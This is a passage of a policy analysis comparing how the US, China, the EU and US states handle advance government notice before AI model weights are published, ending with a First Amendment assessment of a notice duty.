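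Defenders still hadn't finished by the autumn. In October so many serious vulnerabilities became public that some people called the month "Black October", and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that emergency response teams were strained. Some of that strain came from defenders finding and fixing flaws, which was the purpose of the warning. But published fixes can also help attackers before users receive them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla is one of the faster defenders, so the risk is probably greater for slower ones.

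Commey's assumed rate of deployment gives a rough idea of how long a lag defenders need. At that rate, they have a 34% chance of finishing within two months, 50% within about 3.3, 57% within four and 77% within seven. If officials first spend a month testing the closed model and deciding whom to warn, an even chance requires a lag of about 4.3 months. By this estimate, defenders had only slightly better than even odds of finishing in the four to five months between the spring's closed models and GLM-5.3, and a two-month lag like K3.1 Pro's in general ability would usually be too short. The rate is an assumption, though, and some defenders will be much faster or slower.

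The objection is weaker for biology. Nobody regularly publishes measurements of the lag there, although fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on several of OpenAI's biology tests less than four months after o3's release. A few months would also help defenders less than in software. They could tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA in that time, but new vaccines and large stocks of protective equipment usually take longer, and much of that work would be unfinished after four months or even ten. A closed release may also come too late for officials to ask an open-weight developer to filter its training data. For biological abilities, officials therefore need to hear from the open-weight developer itself, however long the lag is.

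## Do US federal arrangements treat open weights differently?

The US government has arranged to see some closed models before release but has reportedly exempted open-weight models, the reverse of the policy the five-step argument supports. The exemption comes from a framework that officials drew up under the June 2026 executive order and showed to companies in August. The order itself doesn't distinguish between models by how they are released. The administration has kept the framework secret, so most of what is known about the exemption comes from anonymous sources.

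### The order of June 2026

The White House order is about hacking. It directs several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, whether it was released as open weights or through an API.

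The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The framework would also let them give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners, who get early access to help protect critical infrastructure.

Some reports, including one by PPC Land, describe this as access up to 30 days before public release. In the order's text, the period is up to 30 days before release to partners, so officials could see a model well over a month before the public does. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials access for one day would still comply. The order creates no waiting period.

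The order never mentions open weights or open source. It defines covered models by what they can do, so an open-weight model above the NSA's threshold would be covered. The access provision fits such a model less well, because a developer that publishes weights to everyone at once has no earlier release to partners. Officials would have to count back from the publication date or persuade the developer to give partners access first, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

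Under another clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. "Publication" and "distribution" are natural words for putting weights online, so the disclaimer seems to cover open-weight releases as well as API deployments. It doesn't remove the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable 5.

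### The August framework

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. A government records index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). On Tuesday 4 August, officials went through the framework with leading AI companies. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among them.

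Reports of the exemption appeared within a day. *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (Reuters, 2026) cites two sources for the administration's decision. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), in Politico, cites three people who gave much the same account. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that the government would ask for models only from makers of closed US systems with state-of-the-art hacking and cybersecurity skills.

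CAISI already tests leading open-weight models after their release, so Reuters' sources were probably talking about testing under the framework.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, which exempts open-weight models however capable they are. The framework also states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after release. Restrictions would achieve least at that point, but the definition also excludes open models from review before release, when officials could learn most from early access.

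During the 30-day review of a closed model, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to share versions close to the final release, which makes test results more relevant to what customers will get.

According to Axios, the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Ramkumar's sources thought it would probably force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to work with the administration, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to. Meta and SpaceX could therefore avoid review even for closed models.

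Testing whether a model is state of the art is a poor way to decide which open-weight models to review. GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced ten days after the White House meeting, was behind the best closed models but still added a lot to what criminals could download. An American model with the same abilities could have escaped the review even without the exemption for open models. A fixed threshold of hacking ability, which seems to be what the June order means, would be more likely to cover it.

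The definition also leaves hosted-first releases uncertain. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API for 12 days before publishing the weights. If an American developer did the same, its model would be closed at launch and open 12 days later. It is unclear from the accounts of the framework which status would count.

In principle, the exemption rewards developers for releasing open weights, which they cannot recall. Few companies would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid a month's review. Avoiding the review could matter more to a developer already undecided about whether to release the weights, especially if the Center for American Progress is right that the framework is voluntary in name only.

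### Where the accounts differ

Ramkumar describes the exemption as covering open models made by US companies, as does *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Reuters and Politico mention no such limit. The company SmarterX cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese open-weight models also appear to be exempt.

The difference probably matters little for the review itself. The framework depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, and a Chinese developer has little reason to hand over an unreleased model. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy as saying the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

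The difference matters more for what the government might do after a Chinese model comes out. Axios lists several measures that the administration has considered:

- putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence
- restrictions based on supply-chain security
- an official advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models
- an order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches

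All of these would restrict or discourage the use of an existing model, but none would give officials advance notice of a new one. Officials would still depend on public announcements like Moonshot's.

The accounts also differ on how long the exemption will last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, reports that officials at the August meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models. Xinhua reports that "other" open-weight models, even if exempt at first, may have to undergo review if their abilities jump. "Other" could mean foreign models, or any open-weight model that later improves.

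Later that month, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back*. It isn't publicly known whether the administration had made that change by early December. Even if it has, a "frontier-level" test could miss models like GLM-5.3, as the state-of-the-art test could.

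### Why leave open models out?

None of the accounts from Reuters, Politico, Axios and the Daily Signal quotes an official explaining the exemption. Mitchell reports that the framework is being kept secret for national security reasons and because the document is still changing, but those reasons don't explain the exemption.

The exemption fits the administration's stated policy. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan has a section encouraging open-source and open-weight AI (Open Source Initiative, *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*). In a briefing on the June order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke of "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem", according to Semafor. An unnamed senior official at the same briefing left open the possibility of later action on China-related concerns about open models.

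Outside observers have inferred more specific motives. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models after the recent attention to Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seems more afraid of a few closed AI companies dominating the market than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the policy could also help Chinese open-source companies, which is "probably not what they want".

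Industry pressure is another possible explanation. Nvidia develops open-weight models, and Mitchell reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary the week before the framework meeting. The timing doesn't show that Huang asked for the exemption, or that the government granted it to benefit Nvidia.

Differences in capability offer a more technical justification. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the top US models, though they don't present this as the administration's reason. Closed models usually show roughly what open ones will soon be able to do, so officials with few testers might reasonably start by testing closed models.

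### What the government has withheld

The administration has resisted attempts to make the framework public. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, then sued to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement about the documents in September, but the administration later declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

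The refusal came in a letter of 30 October from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Bot Mutiny, the government found 30 relevant records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and also cited a cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege.

The index of withheld records still gives some detail about early access to closed models. It lists 28 records, mostly emails to AI laboratories, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The records date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials had begun clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework and a day before OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 preview to government-approved organisations.

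A provider can restrict a closed model to a list of approved partners for as long as it wants. For an open-weight model, such a list could only give selected defenders a head start before publication.

Officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview meeting, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). These developers can read in the news that they are exempt, but because the framework is secret, they can't check the definition or see what would end the exemption. A coalition from the left and the right wants the administration to publish the framework.

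Some secrecy may be justified, because developers could train models to pass the government's hacking tests if it published them. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that this risk did not justify hiding how the program works. The June order requires a classified benchmarking process but does not say that the framework itself should be secret.

### The 2023 order

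President Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, models above a threshold of computing power. Companies had to report their training plans, the results of safety tests, who held the model's weights and how they protected the weights from theft.

The threshold was 10^26 mathematical operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower figure was meant to cover specialised biology models, which the June 2026 order would cover only if they were also good at hacking.

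The reporting duty applied to open and closed models alike. Officials would have heard about a large open-weight model while the developer was still training it, perhaps early enough to ask for changes to the training data. But the order did not specifically require a company to report a model's release date or whether it would publish the weights.

The threshold was also high for the open-weight models of the time. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, would have fallen below it. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, and training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so the total was about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, or around a third of the threshold.

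The order's only specific provision for open weights was a study, which led to NTIA's 2024 report. In an interview about the report published in Fortune (2024), Alan Davidson, an assistant secretary of commerce, said, "We recognize the importance of open systems." Trump revoked the order, including its reporting requirement, on 20 January 2025.

| | 2023 order | June 2026 order | August 2026 framework, as reported |
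|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of training computation | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks |
| What developers do | Must report on training, security and tests | May give access for up to 30 days | May submit the model for a 30-day review |
| Treatment of open weights | Same reports as closed models, plus a separate study | Not mentioned | Excluded |

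### Bills in Congress

Bills in Congress could replace the voluntary arrangement with legal duties, but some of their remedies would work much better for API models than for open weights. If the developer of an open-weight model received a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act, it could close its own service but couldn't shut down copies held by others. The House bill to extend export controls to remote access also fits API customers better than people who download the weights.

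Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which leaked in October. The Next Web reported that it would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a rule would make early notice especially important for open weights. The government would have to learn of the planned release, test the model and win in court before the developer published the weights. With an API model, it could still go to court after launch and prevent some of the harm.

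Nolan also points to a bipartisan proposal called the FRONTIER Act. In any such bill, the definition of a covered model will matter as much as the duties imposed, because a definition alone can exempt open weights, as it does in the August framework.

### Did the government see Ergo or Muse Spark first?

It isn't publicly known whether the government had access to Amazon's Ergo or Meta's open Muse Spark model before release, or whether either company gave notice. The reported exemption means officials did not expect to review open-weight models under the framework, but a company could have shared one anyway.

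Meta took part in the August meeting, and SmarterX says Meta released an open-weight model within days of it, but attending doesn't show that a company gave officials access to a model. The government also has testing agreements outside the framework. In May it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Amazon and Meta were not among them, although either could have a separate arrangement.

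Ergo would have been a useful model to test early. By Raschka's measure, it had about the same general ability at its release on 1 December as Claude Fable 5, which the government forced off the market in June because of its hacking ability. Ergo may be much worse at hacking than Fable 5, and GLM-5.3 had been available to download since August, so releasing Ergo may have added little risk. But if officials had no access before 1 December, they could test the weights only after everyone else could download them.

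## Do China, the European Union or US states set different rules for weights?

The August framework in the United States covers closed models and reportedly leaves out open weights. Under China's new export rules, Chinese developers have in practice had to register with the government since 16 October 2026 before publishing the weights of some new models, but not before selling foreigners access to the same models through an API. The EU and California each apply much the same duties to open-weight releases as to API deployments.

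### Which models China's draft covers

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. Companies may not export a prohibited technology under any circumstances, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They can apply for a licence to export a restricted one. The ministries took public comments until 15 November.

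An October 2026 article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang gives the tests for large models, and the ministry itself named two entries on hacking.

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category | Prohibited |
| Models trained on "important data", the next category down | Restricted |
| Models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or with at least 2 trillion weights, or among the world's ten most capable | Restricted |
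| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited |
| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Restricted |

Several well-known models would meet the third test. Nanfengchuang puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but the magazine counts it among the global top ten. Others might not, because EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft doesn't specify which rankings count. A ranking is also a strange measure of danger, because a model can drop out of the top ten when rivals improve, even if its own abilities haven't changed.

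The entries on hacking are harder to apply. The ban would clearly cover a program built only to write malware. It is less clear whether a general model that is good at finding and exploiting flaws, such as GLM-5.3, would count as a listed technology, and if so, which one. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft doesn't name GLM-5.3, and Z.AI made the weights available two weeks after announcing the model on 14 August. That was about seven weeks before the draft, which in any case exempts technology that is already public.

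### Is publishing weights an export?

The ministries' notice requires a company to register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses a Chinese technology for use abroad, or lets a foreign entity become the technology's owner or actual controller. The ministry can add other cases. The notice doesn't mention publishing weights, but doing so could count as licensing for use abroad, because an open licence permits people in every country to use the model.

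A ministry spokesperson removed most of the doubt the same day by telling reporters that the open-sourcing of AI technology was among the kinds of "technology export" that would qualify for automatic licences (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The ministry therefore appears to consider open-sourcing an export, since it would otherwise not need an export licence of any kind.

Developers have acted on the same reading. MiniMax, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, told the stock exchange on 23 October that it had completed the registration it needed to open-source some models and license them abroad, according to 钛媒体's *MINIMAX：完成近期已发布及预期将发布模型的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). DeepSeek registered too. Yuyuan Tantian, a media account belonging to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that both companies then went ahead with open-source release and overseas licensing.

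The way a model reaches foreign users makes a large difference under the draft. The spokesperson's answers imply the following treatment for a model in the restricted category:

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment once the catalogue takes effect |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign users through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
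| Runs the model abroad on its own cloud | Covered, but can get an automatic licence |
| Installs the model locally for a foreign customer | Covered, and needs an ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Covered, but can get an automatic licence |
| Passes on weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry says its test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. That explains why the controls don't cover APIs, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. It doesn't fully explain the second row, because a lightweight model on a phone in Jakarta is also a copy of the weights outside China. The ministry may consider such models too weak to matter.

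Some cases are still unsettled. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that researchers at major Chinese laboratories want to know whether the rules apply when they train or run models on foreign companies' servers abroad. The spokesperson mentioned only restricted models when excluding APIs, so it's unclear whether a company could sell foreigners access to a prohibited one.

The draft seems to make publishing a prohibited model illegal. Liu Hongmei, a Beijing lawyer who took part in discussions of the rules, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies cannot export prohibited technologies and can seek licences only for restricted ones. If that also applies to open-sourcing, a developer could not lawfully publish weights trained on core data. But the ban would be meant to keep the data secret, and a model can be very dangerous without containing any Chinese secrets.

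### What the registration tells the government

Registration is the only part of the package in force. It applies from 16 October, including to exports already under way on that date, until the revised catalogue takes effect. The developer fills in an online form with its own details and the recipient's, the destination country or region, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal.

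This form suits a sale to a foreign company, but an open-weight release has no single recipient or destination and is usually free. The notice doesn't have to include the model's weights, safety test results or the dangers that defenders should prepare for, so officials would learn little about what a model could do. In 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), a founder of a Chinese AI start-up said that smaller firms had long had to judge for themselves what was allowed, and had been cautious abroad as a result. The registration rule still leaves much of this judgment to companies, which decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list.

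The ministries set no minimum time between registration and export. DeepSeek and MiniMax both completed the process within a week of the rule's first day, far less time than a serious test of hacking or biological abilities would take. The spokesperson expects automatic licences to work almost as quickly, with companies able to export as soon as they report, so an automatic licence works like bare notice even though it is formally an approval requirement.

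Even so, the Chinese government has learned about some models before their release. MiniMax's registration covered forthcoming models as well as recent ones, so officials knew the company planned to publish new weights. I know of no clearer case of a government receiving notice specifically because a developer intended to open-source a model.

The rule is also clear about models offered through an API before their weights are published, a case the US framework leaves uncertain. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API and published the weights 12 days later, while the registration rule was in force. If the ministry accepts Artificial Analysis' main index, the model would meet the top-ten test, and Moonshot would have needed to register before publishing the weights but not before the API launch.

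Any warning goes to Beijing, though, even when people anywhere in the world can download the weights. A Chinese registration doesn't help the people defending a hospital in Ohio or Osaka unless Chinese officials pass the information on. They could now do so with the United States. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the two countries set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI in September. The October notice doesn't require officials to use the channel for planned releases.

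### Security, or keeping technology in China?

The ministry gives both safety and openness as reasons for the draft. Its spokesperson said that non-state groups could use AI-generated malware against critical infrastructure, and that controls should keep humans in charge of AI. The spokesperson also said that China wants to encourage open source, so open-sourcing gets automatic licences. The registration has the more modest purpose of showing officials what companies want to export and guarding against export risks.

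Chinese commentary puts more weight on keeping valuable technology at home. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report by the state media outlet Global Times, analysts said the catalogue needed updating to prevent the outflow of core technologies. Nanfengchuang connects the draft to Manus, an AI agent company that developed its product in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was off. The three triggers for registration (a transfer of ownership, a licence for use abroad and a change of control) closely match that kind of deal.

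This purpose helps explain why, under the draft, a developer needs an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one foreign customer but gets an automatic licence to give the same model to everyone. The rule makes more sense as industrial policy than as a safeguard against misuse. A safeguard should be stricter about open release, since a single customer is identifiable, bound by a contract and has something to lose. But open models win foreign users and developers for Chinese companies, whereas a private sale may give an advantage to one foreign rival. According to EconoTimes, Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that Beijing prefers to keep intellectual property and research in China while selling access abroad.

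China's rules are therefore weak evidence that its government accepts the argument from irreversibility, but they do give it a mechanism it could tighten. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Reuters reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had convened Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that went as far as barring public release. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, concludes that Beijing isn't stopping the outflow of models now but is making clear that it can. Officials could do so by removing open-sourcing from the list of exports that get automatic licences, which would let them refuse individual releases.

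### The EU's early notification

The EU asks for notice of powerful models in general. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning possible serious harm across the EU. That threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft. Llama 3.1 405B would exceed the EU's threshold, though it was below the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

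A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it learns that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training starts. Suppose a developer decides in January to start a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations in February and hopes to release the model in September. It should notify the Commission in January or soon after, about seven months before release. At that point officials could still ask the developer to filter its training data.

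Recital 112 of the Act, which explains this deadline, describes early information as "especially important" for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement" after release. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and the binding article gives every provider the same two weeks. The article doesn't require providers to state when or how they will release a model, but the Commission's AI Office can request technical documentation that covers the release date, distribution method and licence.

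The Act exempts open-source developers from preparing that technical documentation and the information package for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people freely use, change and redistribute it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences with conditions such as a ban on commercial use or a cap on the number of users. Meta's Llama licences would fail this test because they require the largest companies to ask for separate permission.

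The EU's exemption for open models doesn't cover those with systemic risk. A provider of such a model has the full set of duties even if it gives the weights away, including adversarial testing, reporting of serious incidents and protection against theft. An open-weight developer outside Europe has the same duties if it places such a model on the EU market. The exemption therefore reduces the duties for small open models but not for frontier ones, which is close to the opposite of the US framework.

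### What the Code of Practice adds before release

The Act sets requirements for providers of systemic-risk models, and the Code of Practice sets out how they can show compliance. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused in July 2025. A signatory must settle its general safety framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market, and give the AI Office a copy within five business days of settling it. The AI Office may therefore have the framework for only about a week before release.

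The report on the model itself is due by the time the model reaches the market, so it can arrive on launch day. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report at launch and the full one up to 15 business days later. If officials find a problem in the full report on an API model, they can still ask the provider to restrict access. If the weights were published at launch, people may have had up to three weeks to download copies that the provider can't restrict.

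The Code doesn't set an earlier deadline for open weights, but it takes account of them in other ways. Signatories must choose safeguards that suit their release method and can withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning. Filters on a developer's own servers can't meet that standard once the weights are public. Among other measures, the Code suggests that developers hold back the weights at first while they gradually widen access, which amounts to a hosted-first release. The duty to protect weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them.

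The Act and the Code treat hosted-first releases differently. The Act defines placing on the market as making a model available for the first time, so a developer that launches a model on an API in March and publishes the weights in June places it on the market in March. Under the Code, the developer would probably have to update its report before the June release, because publishing the weights changes the risks so much. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still manage those risks, but the Act sets no fixed date for telling the AI Office that the weights are coming.

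### What can a recall order do to weights?

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, but has no separate definitions for models. Withdrawal means preventing further supply, and recall means getting the system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. An API provider can do both by switching the model off. The publisher of an open-weight model can stop supplying it, but can't get back or disable other people's copies, even if it is fined.

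A recall could still affect some European businesses indirectly. Companies that run the model in their own products would know that regulators considered it dangerous, and anyone who had altered it enough to become a provider would have duties of their own. But the power to restrict supply of the weights is most useful before publication, and the AI Act doesn't make clear whether the Commission may use it before a model's first release. If it may, the early notification would be far more useful.

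### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights meets this definition, and "copying" describes a download better than API access, since API customers never receive a copy of the model.

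California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. State officials can read the report when the public does, and the law does not require developers to notify the government before a release, whether through an API or as open weights.

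Officials may still learn about a powerful model before its release. The largest developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. A developer might use this summary to describe the dangers of an unreleased model it has been using internally. But the summary doesn't have to mention a planned release, and a model could go from training to publication between two summaries.

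The definition of "deploy" excludes access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer can give weights to outside testers without publishing anything. The exclusion does not cover a defender-first window, because a bank that searches its own software with the model is using the model rather than evaluating it. The developer would probably have to publish its transparency report when the window opened, so attackers as well as defenders would learn what was coming. If the developer later published the same model's weights, it apparently would not have to publish a second report, because the model would be neither new nor substantially modified.

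New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 defined "deploy" more broadly, to include a developer's own use of a model. The amended act follows California's approach of relying on published frameworks and reports of past incidents. Large developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November that New York had opened registration for large frontier developers. The state can use registration to learn which companies to watch, but not when they will release a model.

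Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. A yearly audit can show whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but it won't help officials prepare for a particular model unless it happens to fall just before the release.

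### How the rules compare

Of these regimes, only China's requires developers to give separate notice before publishing weights. The EU can learn of a model much earlier, but it won't necessarily learn that the weights will be public. The US federal arrangement gives officials the best access, but reportedly only to models that their developers could still withdraw.

| Regime | Trigger | Timing | Recipient | Treatment of weights | Treatment of APIs |
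|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, registration since October 2026 | Export of a listed technology | Before export, with no minimum period | Ministry of Commerce | Covered in practice, unless already public | Outside |
| China, draft catalogue | Export of a prohibited or restricted technology | Before export | Chinese export authorities | Automatic licence if restricted, apparently banned if prohibited | Outside for restricted models |
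| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or expecting to | European Commission | Same as APIs | Same as weights |
| EU Code of Practice, signatories only | Placing a systemic-risk model on the market | By the market date, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | Same deadline, but safeguards must suit open release | Same deadline |
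| California, SB 53 | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment | The public | Same as APIs | Same as weights |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Size of the developer, and safety incidents | Incident reports within 72 hours | State authorities | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Illinois, SB 315, from 2027 | Size of the developer | Yearly audits from 2028 | Independent auditor | Audit not tied to a release | Audit not tied to a release |
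| US federal practice, voluntary | Closed, state-of-the-art model with national security risks | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Federal agencies | Reportedly exempt | Covered |

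## Would a duty to give notice before publishing weights be lawful and workable?

A US law requiring large companies to notify the government before publishing weights would have a reasonable chance of surviving a free-speech challenge, but its chances would be much worse if it let officials delay or forbid the release. The closest precedent is a rule on encryption software that the Commerce Department introduced in 2000 and mostly dropped in 2021. The rule required very little of publishers, but small ones often ignored it, and there is little sign that it achieved much.

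### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which let the government stop speech before anyone hears it. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* describes a "heavy presumption" against them. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If publishing weights counts as speech, requiring developers to get a licence first would be a prior restraint.

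The main precedents concern encryption software. In the 1990s, US export rules treated this software much like a weapon, and people needed a licence to post it online. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley PhD student who had written an encryption program, Snuffle, sued in 1995. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. She later ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

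In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one. It found that the rules burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. But the court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion, so the opinion isn't binding.

The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals also held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech. But because code performs a function as well as expressing ideas, the court applied a less demanding test called intermediate scrutiny. The government had to show that the harms it wanted to prevent were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would directly reduce them.

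In comments to NTIA, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties nonprofit, considered how these cases might apply to weights. It pointed out that the courts relied on programmers' ability to read source code, whereas nobody can read weights directly. But it argued that weights may be more expressive than encryption code, because they reflect a vast amount of human language and imagery, and people use them to produce more. The First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak.

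NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* cites people on both sides of whether the First Amendment protects distributing model weights. The Abundance Institute compared weights to object code, which also communicates information to a computer. Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

Weights can probably count as speech even though people can't read them, because a third appeals court held in 2001 that object code can be expressive too. But developers publish weights mainly so that people can run the model, so a court would probably also consider what the weights do and apply something like the *Junger* test. This is a guess, because no court has ruled on weights yet.

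Under that test, the evidence of danger matters a great deal. The Center for Democracy & Technology said in 2024 that the evidence did not yet show a material marginal risk from open models in areas such as biological and nuclear weapons. The government could now make a stronger case about hacking by citing AISI's finding that Kimi K3 can attack weakly defended networks, or the working Firefox exploits that GLM-5.3 built from published security fixes. This evidence better supports a rule for models that are good at hacking than one for every model above a threshold of training computation. The Center criticised such thresholds as poorly connected to specific risks.

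### Notice, waiting and permission

A duty to get permission is the hardest to defend. The Center for Democracy & Technology thinks it would almost certainly fail without clear criteria, time limits and prompt review by a court. A waiting period is milder, but it still stops the developer from publishing for a while.

A duty to notify leaves the developer free to publish. According to the nonprofit, requiring notice at or after publication doesn't raise the problem of prior restraint. It is less certain that requiring notice before publication would be lawful. A court might see it as an informal prior restraint, because it gives officials a chance to press the developer not to publish, or might accept it as necessary for the government to respond to a serious risk.

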